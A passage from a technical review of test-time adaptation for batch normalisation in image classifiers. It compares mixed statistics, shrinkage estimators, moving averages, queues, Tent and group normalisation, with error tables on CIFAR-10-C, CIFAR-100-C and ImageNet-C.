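| TTN | 11.67 | 12.13 | 13.93 | 15.83 | 17.99 |
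| CIFAR-100-C, unadapted | 46.75 | 46.75 | 46.75 | 46.75 | 46.75 |
| Fixed stored weight of 0.9 (α-BN) | 39.72 | 39.99 | 41.34 | 42.66 | 45.64 |
| Pseudo-count | 36.56 | 38.19 | 41.18 | 43.26 | 44.01 |
| TTN | 35.58 | 36.73 | 41.08 | 46.67 | 57.71 |

TTN is the best method for batches of four or more images but the worst for single images, where on CIFAR-100-C it gives a higher error than not using it. Its weights suit batches of 200 images, the size used to learn them. Learning the weights with batches of varying size reduced the CIFAR-10-C error for single images from 17.99% to 17.22%. Multiplying all batch weights by 0.4 reduced it to 15.17% but raised the error for batches of 200 to 13.20%.

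Learning separate weights also helps only modestly. Averaged over six batch sizes, TTN has an error of 13.89% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 13.91% for a constant batch weight of 0.2 in all channels. However, using a constant weight requires knowing in advance that 0.2 is a good value.

On ImageNet-C with 64 images, Su and colleagues found a lower error for α-BN than for batch estimates alone (63.38% against 68.60%), while Lim and colleagues found a higher one (86.06% against 74.24%). Both groups used a ResNet-50, but its unadapted error was 82.00% in one case and 93.34% in the other, so the networks or the image processing must differ. TTN had an error of 72.21% with 64 images and 88.49% with one.

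Lim and colleagues also tested natural shifts, using batches of two images and a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, and higher is better.

| Test images | Stored statistics | Batch estimates | TTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K (American roads) | 43.50 | 43.12 | 47.40 |
| Mapillary (worldwide streets) | 54.37 | 47.61 | 56.92 |
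| Cityscapes (no shift) | 76.15 | 72.94 | 75.09 |

Two images were too few for batch estimates alone, but mixing those estimates with the stored statistics worked better than using the stored statistics alone. Without a shift, mixing still reduces performance by about one point.

Mixing reduces the extra error caused by sorted streams but doesn't eliminate it. When Lim and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C by class and used batches of 200, the error was 77.60% with batch estimates alone and 35.75% with TTN's mixed statistics. The TTN error was still almost twice that of the unadapted model.

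Smaller batches can work better when a batch would otherwise contain several domains. On a stream with all 15 corruptions, the error of α-BN fell from 39.85% with batches of 200 images to 34.47% with batches of one. A single image's statistics are noisy but reflect its own corruption, and the large weight on the stored statistics limits the noise.

### Why a large shift can favour the stored statistics

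As the shift grows, the bias-variance formula gives the stored statistics less weight, whereas the rule of Su and colleagues gives them more. Su and colleagues do this for stability, because target statistics change from batch to batch and they consider a layer with a large divergence more at risk from these changes.

Part of the conflict may come from how they measure the shift, because sampling error inflates the measured divergence. In an unshifted Gaussian channel, the expected divergence is about 1/n_eff, which is 0.006 for 160 independent observations and 0.077 for 13. A large divergence can therefore reflect noisy estimates, in which case the bias-variance argument also supports putting more weight on the stored statistics.

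This rule works less well for large batches, where most of the divergence reflects a real difference between the domains. But if the trained weights tolerate only limited changes in the statistics, it could still help to limit the change in the layers that would change most. The rule's effect is also limited, because the weight on the stored statistics never exceeds one half.

Su and colleagues tested the rule using target estimates pooled over successive batches. On ImageNet-C, it lowered the error from 84.74% to 68.79% with one image per batch, from 69.79% to 64.87% with four, and from 66.22% to 64.15% with 64. On CIFAR-10-C, it lowered the error by 3.9 points with one image per batch but made almost no difference with four or more.

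The comparison is between the rule and no mixing, so a constant stored weight of, say, 0.25 in every layer might have achieved much of the same gain. On ImageNet-C, α-BN without pooling has an average error of 65.53% over five batch sizes, slightly lower than the full method's 65.74%. TTN also does well on nearly the opposite principle, giving the batch more weight in channels that are sensitive to a shift. The evidence for mixing is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rule.

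### James-Stein shrinkage across channels

A layer estimates the means of many channels at once, and a result from statistics shows how to use this. In 1956, Charles Stein proved that when one estimates three or more means from Gaussian data, the usual sample means do not have the smallest possible total squared error. Moving all of them towards a fixed point reduces the expected total, whatever the true means are. The James-Stein estimator does this with

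v + [1 − (c − 2) · τ²/‖m − v‖²] · (m − v)

Here m is the list of c batch means, v is the fixed point and τ² is the sampling variance of each mean. If the batch means lie far from v compared with their sampling error, the bracket is close to 1 and the formula hardly changes them. The guarantee covers the total error across channels, so the estimates for individual channels can get worse.

The stored means are a natural choice for v. With 64 channels of variance 1, eight independent values in each and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, τ² is 1/8, ‖m − v‖² is about 12, and the bracket is 1 − 62/(8 · 12) = 0.35. The best batch weight for this shift is 8/(16 + 8) = 0.33. The estimator's weight is close to the best one, although the shift is not an input, because the average squared shift is estimated from all 64 channels.

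*Improving Normalization with the James-Stein Estimator* (Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu, 2023) shrinks towards zero instead and applies the formula to both means and variances. It replaces the sampling variance τ² with the variance of the batch means across channels, which does not decrease as the batch grows. If half of 64 channels have mean 1 and half have mean −1, the bracket is 1 − 62/64 ≈ 0.03, so the formula shrinks every mean to about 3% of its value, even if the batch is large enough to estimate the means exactly.

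A network trained with this rule can adjust its weights to it. Training a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet this way raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 77.2%. A smaller network gained 1.7 percentage points with training batches of 32 and 1.4 with batches of 1,024. Given the formula, better estimates probably don't explain all of the gain. Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu describe their method as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

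### A different formula for variances

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, object to using the same formula for variances. Estimated means are approximately normal, but estimated variances follow a scaled chi-square distribution. They cannot be negative, and their scatter is proportional to the true variance, so the James-Stein result for means does not cover them. Ivolgina and colleagues keep the formula for means and replace the one for variances with

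n/(n + 1) · s² + k · V

where V is the geometric mean of the estimated variances of all channels. The first term is the sum of squares divided by n + 1, the divisor with the smallest squared error for Gaussian data. The second pulls the low estimates up. The constant k may lie between 0 and an upper limit, which is 0.50 for 64 channels with eight values each.

If all 64 channels have the same variance, dividing by n + 1 alone gives a relative mean squared error of 0.222. Adding the second term lowers it to 0.200 at the upper limit and to 0.175 at half the limit. Ivolgina and colleagues used boundary values in their experiments and found that moderate changes made little difference.

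The formula works less well when the channels have very different variances. If V is 1 and a channel's true variance is 0.01, k = 0.5 raises the estimate to about 0.51 and makes the normalised values seven times too small. This barely affects the total squared error, because most of that error comes from channels with large variances. If a single channel is constant across the batch, V is zero and no channel is corrected.

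The formula also counts every grid position as an independent value. Eight images with a 7 × 7 grid give n = 392, which lowers the upper limit for k to 0.01, whereas the limit would be 0.16 with an effective sample size of 25. The correction therefore almost disappears in the layers where correlated positions make the estimates less precise than they seem.

The accuracy of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 improved from 79.2% to 80.9%, while the version by Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu reached 76.8%. With mild noise added to the features, accuracy was 29.8% with ordinary batch normalisation, 57.5% with the older shrinkage formulas and 60.7% with the new ones. Correcting only the means gave 56.8%, so most of the improvement does not depend on the disputed treatment of variances.

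Neither study re-estimated a trained network's statistics from a few images of a new domain. Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu varied the training batch size on ordinary ImageNet images. Ivolgina and colleagues used batches as small as eight, but they trained their networks with shrinkage and tested them under added noise and deliberate attacks. Both studies shrank the means towards zero, not towards the stored values.

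## Pooling estimates over successive batches

A system that receives four images at a time has seen 400 after a hundred batches. If they all come from one domain, pooling their statistics gives much of the precision of a large batch without delaying predictions. The pooled values become wrong when the domain changes, and the usual way of pooling variances has a bias that more batches do not remove.

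### The moving average and its equivalent sample size

Most methods use the same moving average as in training. After each batch, the layer updates a pooled mean M:

M_new = λ · m + (1 − λ) · M_old

It updates the pooled variance in the same way. Software libraries call the newest batch's weight, λ, the momentum. At λ = 0.1, the newest batch has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9% and the one before that 8.1%.

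A batch k steps back has the weight λ(1 − λ)ᵏ. If the batches are independent and each image supplies one value, every batch mean has variance σₜ²/n. In a weighted sum, these variances count with the squares of the weights, which form a geometric series:

Var(M) = (σₜ²/n) · λ²/(1 − (1 − λ)²) = (σₜ²/n) · λ/(2 − λ)

An estimate from a single batch of n(2 − λ)/λ images would have the same variance. This equivalent sample size is 19n at λ = 0.1 and 199n at λ = 0.01, so batches of four with λ = 0.1 are equivalent to a single batch of 76 images.

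Su and colleagues instead count every batch whose weight exceeds 10% of the newest batch's weight, which gives 21n at λ = 0.1. This is close to 19n only because of the threshold they chose, since a threshold of 5% would give 28n and one of 1% would give 43n. Their formula also leaves out the newest batch.

Both counts assume that the average has been running for a while. If it starts from the first batch, that batch still has a weight of 39% after ten batches at λ = 0.1, and the estimate is only about as precise as a plain average of five batches. Su and colleagues saw poor results in this early phase. Taking a plain average of the first batches avoids the problem. Each new batch k is added with a weight of 1/k until this falls to λ. Setting the momentum to "None" in *BatchNorm1d*, a normalisation layer in the PyTorch software library, also gives a plain average, but with no lower limit on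 the weight.

Averaging reduces variance less when the batches are positively correlated. Suppose the correlation between batch means is 0.9 for neighbouring batches, 0.81 for batches two steps apart, and so on. The variance of M is then larger than it would be for independent batches by a factor of (1 + 0.9(1 − λ))/(1 − 0.9(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.1, M has the same variance as the mean of two independent batches, instead of 19. At λ = 0.01, the equivalent number is about 11, instead of 199.

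### Lag after a change of domain

In the setting that Maharana and colleagues survey, domains follow one another and nothing tells the system when one ends. After k batches from a new domain, the old one still has the weight (1 − λ)ᵏ, so the pooled mean is off by

(1 − λ)ᵏ · (μ_old − μ_new)

Half of this error is gone after seven batches at λ = 0.1, but only after 69 at λ = 0.01.

Suppose each batch has four images with one value per image, the variance is 1 in both domains, and the mean shifts by 1 in the new domain. After k batches from the new domain, the expected squared error of the pooled mean is (1 − λ)²ᵏ plus the sampling variance, where λ is the weight given to each new batch.

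| Batches since the change | λ = 1 (no pooling) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.823 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.135 | 0.819 |
| 50 | 0.250 | 0.013 | 0.367 |
| 250 | 0.250 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

The smaller weight eventually has a tenth of the error of λ = 0.1, but it takes 221 batches to become more accurate. Ten batches after the change, its estimate of the mean is still off by 0.9 standard deviations. With β = 0, a rectified linear unit that should be active for half of the images is then active for either 18% or 82% of them, depending on the direction of the error.

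The best weight therefore depends on how long a domain lasts. In CIFAR-10-C, each corruption lasts for 10,000 images. If we average the squared error over that period, again with a jump of one standard deviation, the best of the weights 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 is 0.01 for batches of one or two images, 0.1 for batches of four or 16, and 1 for batches of 64 or 200.

Su and colleagues choose from the same four weights using a different criterion, which matches the expected number of classes in the pooled sample to that in a training batch and adds a small penalty for a large pool. For CIFAR-10-C, this criterion gives the same weight at all six batch sizes. But it doesn't account for the length of a domain, so it would also choose 0.01 for single images from a camera whose conditions change every hundred images, and the estimates would lag far behind those changes.

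### The variance that averaging loses

Because a batch variance measures the spread around the batch's own mean, it is on average too low by the variance of that mean, which for independent images is the between-image variance divided by n:

E[s²] = σₜ² − Var(image mean)/n

Every batch variance has the same expected shortfall, so averaging a thousand of them does not remove it. At n = 1, the between-image component is missing altogether.

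The two images with 2 × 2 grids from the earlier example, with means of 2 and 7, show the effect. Their joint variance is 6.75, but if they arrive one at a time, each has a variance of 0.5, so the averaged variance is also 0.5. The pooled mean is still 4.5, but with the smaller variance, the value 1 in the first image becomes −4.95 after normalisation instead of −1.35.

The next table shows how much too large the normalised values are in a late layer with 49 positions per image, after enough batches that sampling error no longer matters.

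| Correlation between positions | n = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 9% | 4% |

If a stream is sorted so that every batch of eight contains a single class, as with the eight buses, the average batch variance in that example is 0.88 instead of 4.24, and the normalised values come out 2.2 times too large. Larger single-class batches would not fix this, because they would only raise the average to the within-class variance of 1.

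One of two ways to restore the missing part is to average the raw second moments. The layer keeps a moving average Q of s² + m² and uses Q − M² as the variance. For the two images, s² + m² is 4.5 and 49.5, so with equal weights Q is 27, and 27 − 4.5² gives the correct variance of 6.75.

The other is to average the batch variances as before and add the variance of the batch means, here 0.5 + 6.25. With the same weights, the two methods give identical results. The second also has a convenient running form:

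V_new = (1 − λ) · V_old + λ · s² + λ(1 − λ) · (m − M_old)²

This avoids subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, which can reduce precision in channels with a large mean. A shortfall remains because M has sampling error, but at λ = 0.1 the shortfall is 19 times smaller than before.

With either repair, the variance estimate is too high after the domain changes, because it includes the difference between the old and new means. If the mean moves from 2 to 5, the estimate is too high by 2.25 when the running mean is halfway between them, and this error disappears only as the old domain's weight in the estimate shrinks.

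Su and colleagues average the batch variances without a repair. Zhao and colleagues average standard deviations, which puts the result slightly lower still.

### What the correction in PyTorch does

Software does correct the running variance, but for a different error. According to its documentation, PyTorch follows Ioffe and Szegedy in applying Bessel's correction only to the variance it stores. A forum post, *Running Variance update in torch.nn.functional.batch_norm*, confirms this with the values −1, −1 and 1. Starting from zero with a momentum of 0.1, the running variance became 0.1333, which is a tenth of the variance with divisor 2, whereas divisor 3 would have given 0.0889.

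In an image layer, the number of values includes all positions, as PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* describes the statistics as covering every image, row and column of a channel. The correction therefore treats positions as independent. For a single image with a 7 × 7 grid, it multiplies the variance by 49/48, an increase of 2%, but the variance should increase by 46% if the correlation between positions is 0.3.

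The built-in average is also limited at test time because the layer updates it only in training mode, when it normalises the current batch with the batch's own statistics. The updated average therefore does not affect the predictions for that batch unless the system passes the images through the network again in evaluation mode.

### Results by batch size

Su and colleagues tested the moving average without mixing in the stored statistics. The corruptions followed one another, all at the highest severity. Figures in brackets give the reduction, in percentage points, compared with estimating from each batch separately.

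| Error in % | Unadapted | n = 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.50 | 20.82 (0) | 20.69 (2.4) | 21.26 (10.4) | 21.61 (17.0) | 24.95 (64.9) |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.45 | 35.86 (0.4) | 35.83 (3.8) | 37.71 (15.0) | 41.16 (32.1) | 52.75 (46.2) |
| ImageNet-C | 82.00 | 66.22 (2.4) | 66.64 (4.2) | 69.79 (13.3) | 74.94 (17.8) | 84.74 (14.5) |

For single images on CIFAR-10-C, pooling reduces the error from 89.83% to 24.95%. Much of this gain probably comes from preserving differences between the images' means. Normalising an image alone removes its mean in every channel, but at λ = 0.01 the current image contributes only 1% of the pooled mean, so nearly all of the difference between images remains. The result supports the view that single images fail because normalisation removes their means, although pooling also makes the variance estimates less noisy.

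Sampling error alone does not explain the remaining error. For CIFAR-10-C, the fit a + b/n, with a = 20.1 and b = 47, predicts an error of 20.3% for the equivalent sample of 199 images. The measured error with one image per batch is 4.6 points higher. The excess falls to 1.4 points with two images per batch and 0.5 with four. The missing between-image variance would produce this pattern, since it shrinks as batch size grows. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, single-image batches still give higher error with the moving average than with the stored statistics.

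Pooling helps most when neighbouring images resemble each other. On Zhao and colleagues' dependent CIFAR-100-C stream, it raised accuracy from 27.3% to 63.5%, while on independent images it added only half a point, reaching 64.8%. The final accuracies differ by 1.3 points, so the uncorrected variance seems to have done little harm on the dependent stream. These figures are for networks with fixed weights. Combining pooling with weight updates causes a separate problem.

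### Other sources of extra data

A moving average is one of several ways to estimate normalisation statistics from more than the current batch. The alternatives differ in how many independent images they add and how they respond to a new domain.

| Source of extra data | Independent images behind the estimate | After a change of domain |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, then frozen | n | Wrong until the system collects a new batch |
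| Queue of the last 128 batches | Up to 128n | Old batches leave one by one, or all at once after a reset |
| One-image updates with a falling weight | About 400 in the long run | At the lowest weight, half of the old statistics remain after 138 images |
| Augmented copies of the current image | 1 | No lag |

Nado and colleagues lost little performance when they froze the statistics of a first batch of 500 images. However, they took a new first batch for each corruption and severity, so their experiment assumed that a signal marks each change of domain. A system with batches of eight could pool 63 of them to reach about 500 images and then freeze the result, provided it adds the variance of the batch means to the average variance within batches.

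### A queue of past statistics

*MemBN* (Kang, Kim and colleagues) gives each normalisation layer a queue of the means and variances of the last 128 batches, all weighted equally. Its variance estimate includes the variance of the batch means, so it keeps the between-image component.

A moving average with λ = 0.0155 would have the same sampling error as the queue. It responds faster at first. After 64 batches from a new domain, the old domain has a weight of 37% in the moving average and 50% in the queue. After 128 batches, its weight is still 14% in the moving average but zero in the queue.

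To react faster, Kang and colleagues empty the queues when the domain appears to change. They measure how far the current batch's statistics lie from the queue's average. If this distance exceeds the usual distance of the stored entries by more than 6.5 standard deviations of those entries' distances, or 10 for batches of 16 or fewer, they empty the queues in every layer. A false alarm is harmful with small batches, because the estimates are then as noisy as those from a single batch.

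The following errors are for CIFAR-10-C with successive corruptions and a robustly trained network, whose unadapted error is 18.27%.

| Error in % | n = 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch estimates | 14.48 | 15.04 | 17.38 | 26.23 | 35.43 | 90.00 |
| Moving average | 14.63 | 14.45 | 14.73 | 16.18 | 18.19 | 23.59 |
| Queue without reset | 21.05 | 18.14 | 15.31 | 15.71 | 15.11 | 19.08 |
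| Queue with reset | 14.36 | 14.31 | 14.43 | 14.88 | 15.43 | 17.03 |
| Queue with reset, mixed with stored statistics | 12.33 | 12.13 | 12.02 | 12.10 | 12.19 | 12.29 |

With 200 images per batch, a corruption lasts only 50 batches. Once the queue is full, at least 78 of its 128 entries come from earlier corruptions, and the error is higher than without adaptation. The reset removes this problem.

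For single images, the queue with reset beats the moving average by 6.6 points. On CIFAR-100-C the gap is 10 points (43.20% error against 53.19%), and only the queue improves on the unadapted network's 46.75%. The repaired variance may explain part of the gap, but the two methods may also pool different numbers of images, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

The reset itself lowers the single-image error on CIFAR-10-C by two points, which is puzzling because old entries can affect only the first 128 of the 10,000 images in each corruption. Misclassifying all 128 would add at most 1.3 points to the error.

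Mixing in the stored statistics then reduces the error to about 12% at every batch size. The stored statistics get more weight when the current batch is closer to them, the reverse of Su and colleagues' rule. Their weight is 81% when the batch is equally far from the stored statistics and the queue's average. It falls below 50% only when the batch is more than about nine times as far from the stored statistics as from the queue's average.

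The full method also works on correlated streams. On ImageNet-C with such a stream and batches of 64, a ResNet-18 had an error of 86.10% without adaptation, 96.50% with batch estimates and 74.52% with the queue and mixing. The full method's error rose to 83.23% with single images, probably because 128 neighbouring images often cover too few classes.

### One image at a time, with a falling weight

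Mirza, Micorek and colleagues, in *The Norm Must Go On*, start from the stored statistics and update them after every image. In their method, DUA, the weight of the kth image is

λₖ = 0.1 · 0.94ᵏ + 0.005

The first images therefore move the statistics quickly and later ones add little noise. The stored statistics retain 63% of the weight after five images, 25% after 25 and 12% after 100. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-26 had these errors:

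| Images seen | 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 49.2% | 36.4% | 28.3% | 27.2% |

Recomputing the statistics from the whole test set gave 32.9%. Estimates from fewer than 100 images did better despite using less data. The weight they still gave to the stored statistics might explain this, since mixing in stored statistics also helped with very large batches.

Mirza and colleagues repeated the test with 300 random orders of the images. The standard deviation of the error was 0.4 points after five images and 0.09 after 100. They conclude that the method works with any arrangement of the data. But random shuffling keeps the images independent, so the test does not cover long runs of one class.

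The falling weight is a drawback when domains alternate. In another test, a YOLOv3 detector trained on images from clear days was run on fog, clear weather, fog and clear weather again, with about 100 images in each stage. The score is mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Phase | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 27.1% | 52.7% |
| Clear | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 38.5% | 48.3% |
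| Clear | 80.1% | 86.7% |

The second foggy phase starts higher than the first because some statistics from fog remain. It ends lower, probably because the statistics now update more slowly. Under the formula, the first 100 images replace 88% of the statistics, but once the weight has fallen to 0.005, another 100 replace only 39%. Resetting the weight when the domain changes would restore the speed, but this requires detecting the change.

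### Augmented copies of one image

Flipping, cropping or rotating an image produces more values from the same scene. The copies share the same object, lighting and corruption, so they provide almost no information about the variance between images.

Mirza and colleagues turn each image into a batch of 64 altered copies. When the copies were cropped, flipped and rotated, the error was 29.0% with one copy, 27.1% with eight and 26.8% with 64. Identical copies made no difference, as expected, since they have the same mean and variance as the original. Cropping alone lowered the error from 32.2% to 28.3% even with a single copy. Much of the benefit therefore comes from altering the image, not from a larger sample.

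*MixNorm* combines a slow moving average with statistics from the current image and one altered copy. The average starts from the stored statistics and gives each new image a weight of 0.001. In the long run this is equivalent to averaging about 2,000 images, but the stored statistics still have half the weight after 693 images. *MixNorm* also measures each variance around the image's own mean, so the average gradually loses the variance between images.

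A stream that mixed all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C shows what each component contributes.

| Statistics | Error |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 78.21% |
| Current image and an altered copy | 68.73% |
| Stored statistics | 50.50% |
| Moving average | 38.45% |
| 80% moving average, 20% image and copy | 32.01% |

The moving average describes the mixture of corruptions. Adding the image's own statistics improves it because they reflect the corruption in that image, though they are far too noisy to use alone. More copies did not help on ImageNet-C, where the error rose slightly from 58.16% with one copy to 58.56% with 15.

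On CIFAR-10-C with one corruption at a time, the error was almost independent of batch size, at 21.76% for single images and 21.20% for batches of 200. On ImageNet-C with mixed corruptions, the moving average contributed very little. The speed chosen there was 0.000001 per image, so the stored statistics still had 95% of the weight in the average after all 50,000 images.

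## Updating weights on small batches, and methods that need no batch statistics

The methods described so far change only the means and variances. Many others also update the network's weights using the same unlabelled images. This can raise accuracy further with large batches but ruin it with small ones. Some researchers therefore avoid batch statistics altogether.

### Tent

The best-known method of this kind is Tent, from 2021. It normalises each batch with the batch's own estimates and then takes a gradient step on γ and β, the learned scale and shift of each channel. Without labels, the step cannot reduce the error directly, so it reduces the entropy of the predictions instead:

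H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. The entropy is zero if the network is certain of one class and highest if all classes are equally likely. With two classes, probabilities of 73% and 27% give an entropy of 0.58, while 88% and 12% give 0.37. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones.

In their comparison, Su and colleagues present the corruptions one after another at the highest severity, without resetting the updated weights between them.

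| Error in % | Unadapted | n = 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, batch estimates only | 43.50 | 20.35 | 20.82 | 23.06 | 31.62 | 38.57 | 89.83 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 43.50 | 19.55 | 26.32 | 74.07 | 85.07 | 88.69 | 90.00 |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | 46.45 | 61.12 | 86.49 | 96.07 | 98.40 | 98.79 | 99.00 |
| ImageNet-C, Tent | 82.00 | – | 62.60 | 91.99 | 99.74 | 99.85 | 99.90 |

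On ImageNet-C with 64 images, Tent beats batch estimates alone by six percentage points. With four images on CIFAR-10-C, batch estimates alone still improve on the unadapted network, but Tent has an error of 85.07%, close to random guessing.

### From noisy statistics to damaged weights

With two classes, let M be the difference between their scores and p the probability of the first class. The slope of the entropy is then

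dH/dM = −M · p(1 − p)

A step that lowers the entropy therefore always increases the lead of whichever class is ahead. If sampling error has put the wrong class ahead, the step makes the network more confident in the mistake.

Suppose an image has a correct margin of 0.5 and the sampling error in the margin has a standard deviation of 1. The wrong class then scores higher in 31% of batches. The sampling error reduces the slope's average push towards the right class from 0.12 to 0.07, and the push has a standard deviation of 0.14, twice its average.

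Batch estimates last for only one batch, but changes to γ and β accumulate. Smaller batches also mean more steps. 10,000 images give 50 steps at n = 200 and 2,500 at n = 4. If the steps are independent and the variance of each step's random part is proportional to 1/n, the accumulated random change has a standard deviation 50 times as large at n = 4 as at n = 200. This assumes a constant learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step. Making the learning rate proportional to n would cancel this growth, so part of Tent's failure may come from steps that are too large for small batches.

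Stream length also affects Tent. On the CIFAR-10-C stream whose severity rises and falls, Tent has an error of 26.32% even at n = 200, compared with 13.64% for batch estimates alone and 24.66% for the unadapted network. The corruptions are milder on average, but each passes through nine stages, which leaves more time for errors to accumulate.

The lasting effect of updating weights is clearest in a network with no batch statistics, where only the weights can carry damage from earlier images to later ones. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, ran Tent one image at a time on such a network, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. On brightened images, accuracy was 69.80% when the network started from its original weights, but 1.48% when it had first adapted to ten other corruptions.

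### Why a moving average breaks Tent

Zhao and colleagues found that pooling statistics over successive batches reduced Tent's accuracy from 68.5% to 21.8% on CIFAR-100-C with independent images, even though pooling makes the estimates less noisy.

Tent's parameters can grow without limit because the gradient calculation treats the pooled mean as a constant. Tent keeps changing β to shift the next layer's values, but the pooled mean follows and removes the effect. Ioffe and Szegedy found the same problem in training when they computed the statistics outside the gradient step.

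Zhao and colleagues repair this with test-time batch renormalisation. If M and S are the pooled mean and standard deviation, the layer computes

x̂ = (x − m)/s · r + d, with r = s/S and d = (m − M)/S

Substituting r and d gives (x − M)/S, the same value that the moving average would give. For example, the batch of four images has m = 5.4 and s = 0.834. If M = 5.1 and S = 1, then r = 0.834 and d = 0.3. The value x = 5.9 first becomes 0.60, and then 0.60 · 0.834 + 0.3 = 0.80, which equals (5.9 − 5.1)/1.

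Only the gradient differs. It treats r and d as constants but includes how m and s change with the weights. If every value rises by b, m also rises by b, so x − m stays the same and the gradient shows no benefit from the change. It also shows no benefit from multiplying all values by the same factor.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | Independent images | Dependent order |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, fixed weights | 64.8% | 63.5% |
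| Tent | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| Tent with a moving average | 21.8% | 26.2% |
| Tent with batch renormalisation | 68.8% | 64.1% |

The repair restores Tent's accuracy on independent images and prevents the collapse on dependent ones. On the dependent stream, though, updating the weights adds only 0.6 points over the moving average alone, which is about as much as the variation between runs. The gradient still depends on the current batch through m and s, so very small batches can produce noisy steps.

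The formula comes from Sergey Ioffe's *Batch Renormalization* (2017), which used it to train networks on mini-batches that are small or whose examples are not independent. Ioffe's version starts as ordinary batch normalisation and keeps r and d within limits that widen during training. Zhao and colleagues omit the initial phase and the limits because their network is already trained.

### What group normalisation gains and loses

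Per-sample normalisation avoids the estimation problem. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues compared the options on ImageNet-C. Their table also includes Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that a deep network can train without normalisation layers.

| mCE | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| Batch normalisation, adapted | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |
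| Group normalisation | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| Fixup | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

For the ResNet-50, group normalisation has an mCE of 72.4, which is 4.3 points better than batch normalisation with stored statistics. It needs no target images, and its prediction for each image does not depend on other images. But it is 10.2 points worse than batch normalisation with statistics adapted on all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. Adapting with only eight images and a well-chosen pseudo-count gives an mCE of 65.0, which is still well below group normalisation's.

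Group normalisation cannot correct a shift that affects only some of the channels in a group. Suppose a group has two channels, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and fog raises the mean of the first to 2. The group's mean becomes 1 and its variance 2. After normalisation, the first channel has a mean of 0.71 and the second a mean of −0.71, so the shift has spread to a channel that fog did not affect. Batch normalisation with good estimates of the target statistics would return both channels to mean 0 and variance 1.

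The benchmark favours adapted statistics, and the gap also depends on how the networks were trained. Niu and colleagues used a newer ResNet-50 with group normalisation that reaches 30.6% accuracy at the highest severity without adaptation, just below the 31.4% that Su and colleagues measured for a batch normalisation network whose statistics were estimated from 64 images.

Test-time training, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains the network on a second task, recognising how far an image has been rotated, and then updates the weights on this task for each test image. It uses group normalisation because each update uses only altered copies of one image, from which batch statistics would be inaccurate. Niu and colleagues later found that test-time training can also work with batch normalisation on single images, which they attribute to the 20 altered copies forming a small batch.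 Processing the copies is slow, though, and adapting to 50,000 images took 3,600 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent.

### Collapse without batch statistics

In *Adapt in the Wild*, the 2025 extension of their method SAR, Niu and colleagues tested Tent with different normalisation layers. With batch normalisation, accuracy dropped sharply for batches of fewer than eight samples. Tent was much less sensitive to batch size and to an uneven order of classes when the model used group or layer normalisation.

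But networks with group or layer normalisation can fail too. On severe Gaussian noise with an even mix of classes, Tent made a group normalisation network perform worse than it did without adaptation, while it improved a batch normalisation network. When all 15 corruptions were mixed, Tent lowered accuracy in three of four tests on networks with group or layer normalisation.

In a typical failure, the network gradually assigns every image to the same class. The gradients first grow sharply and then shrink to almost zero. The network does not recover because, once it predicts the same class with probability 1 for every image, the entropy is at its minimum and p(1 − p) is zero, so there is no gradient to update the weights.

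Bias towards some classes can begin long before a full collapse. Zhao and colleagues counted predictions for 10,000 noisy CIFAR-100-C images, split equally among the classes. With pooled statistics and fixed weights, the most frequently predicted class received about 122 more predictions than the least. Tent with batch renormalisation increased this gap to 270, even though accuracy rose from 58.0% to 62.2%. Giving images from frequently predicted classes less weight in the update reduced the gap to 122 again and raised accuracy to 63.9%.

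SAR uses three measures to prevent collapse. It skips images whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum, because many of them produce large, noisy gradients. For the remaining images, it computes the gradient after a small weight change chosen to raise the entropy as much as possible, which favours weights that are less sensitive to a bad step. Finally, it restores earlier weights if the average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse.

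The extension, SAR², also keeps a moving average of the features for each predicted class. It penalises correlations between features and requires the classifier to assign equal probability to every class at the mean of these class averages, because a network that favours one class there is biased.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-C, one image at a time | Unadapted | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
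| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6% | 21.5% | 34.5% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% | 67.4% |

The averages hide large differences between corruptions. With group normalisation, Tent raises accuracy on pixelated images from 28.4% to 49.2% but lowers it on fog from 33.6% to 1.4%. The networks also differ in architecture and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the normalisation layer.

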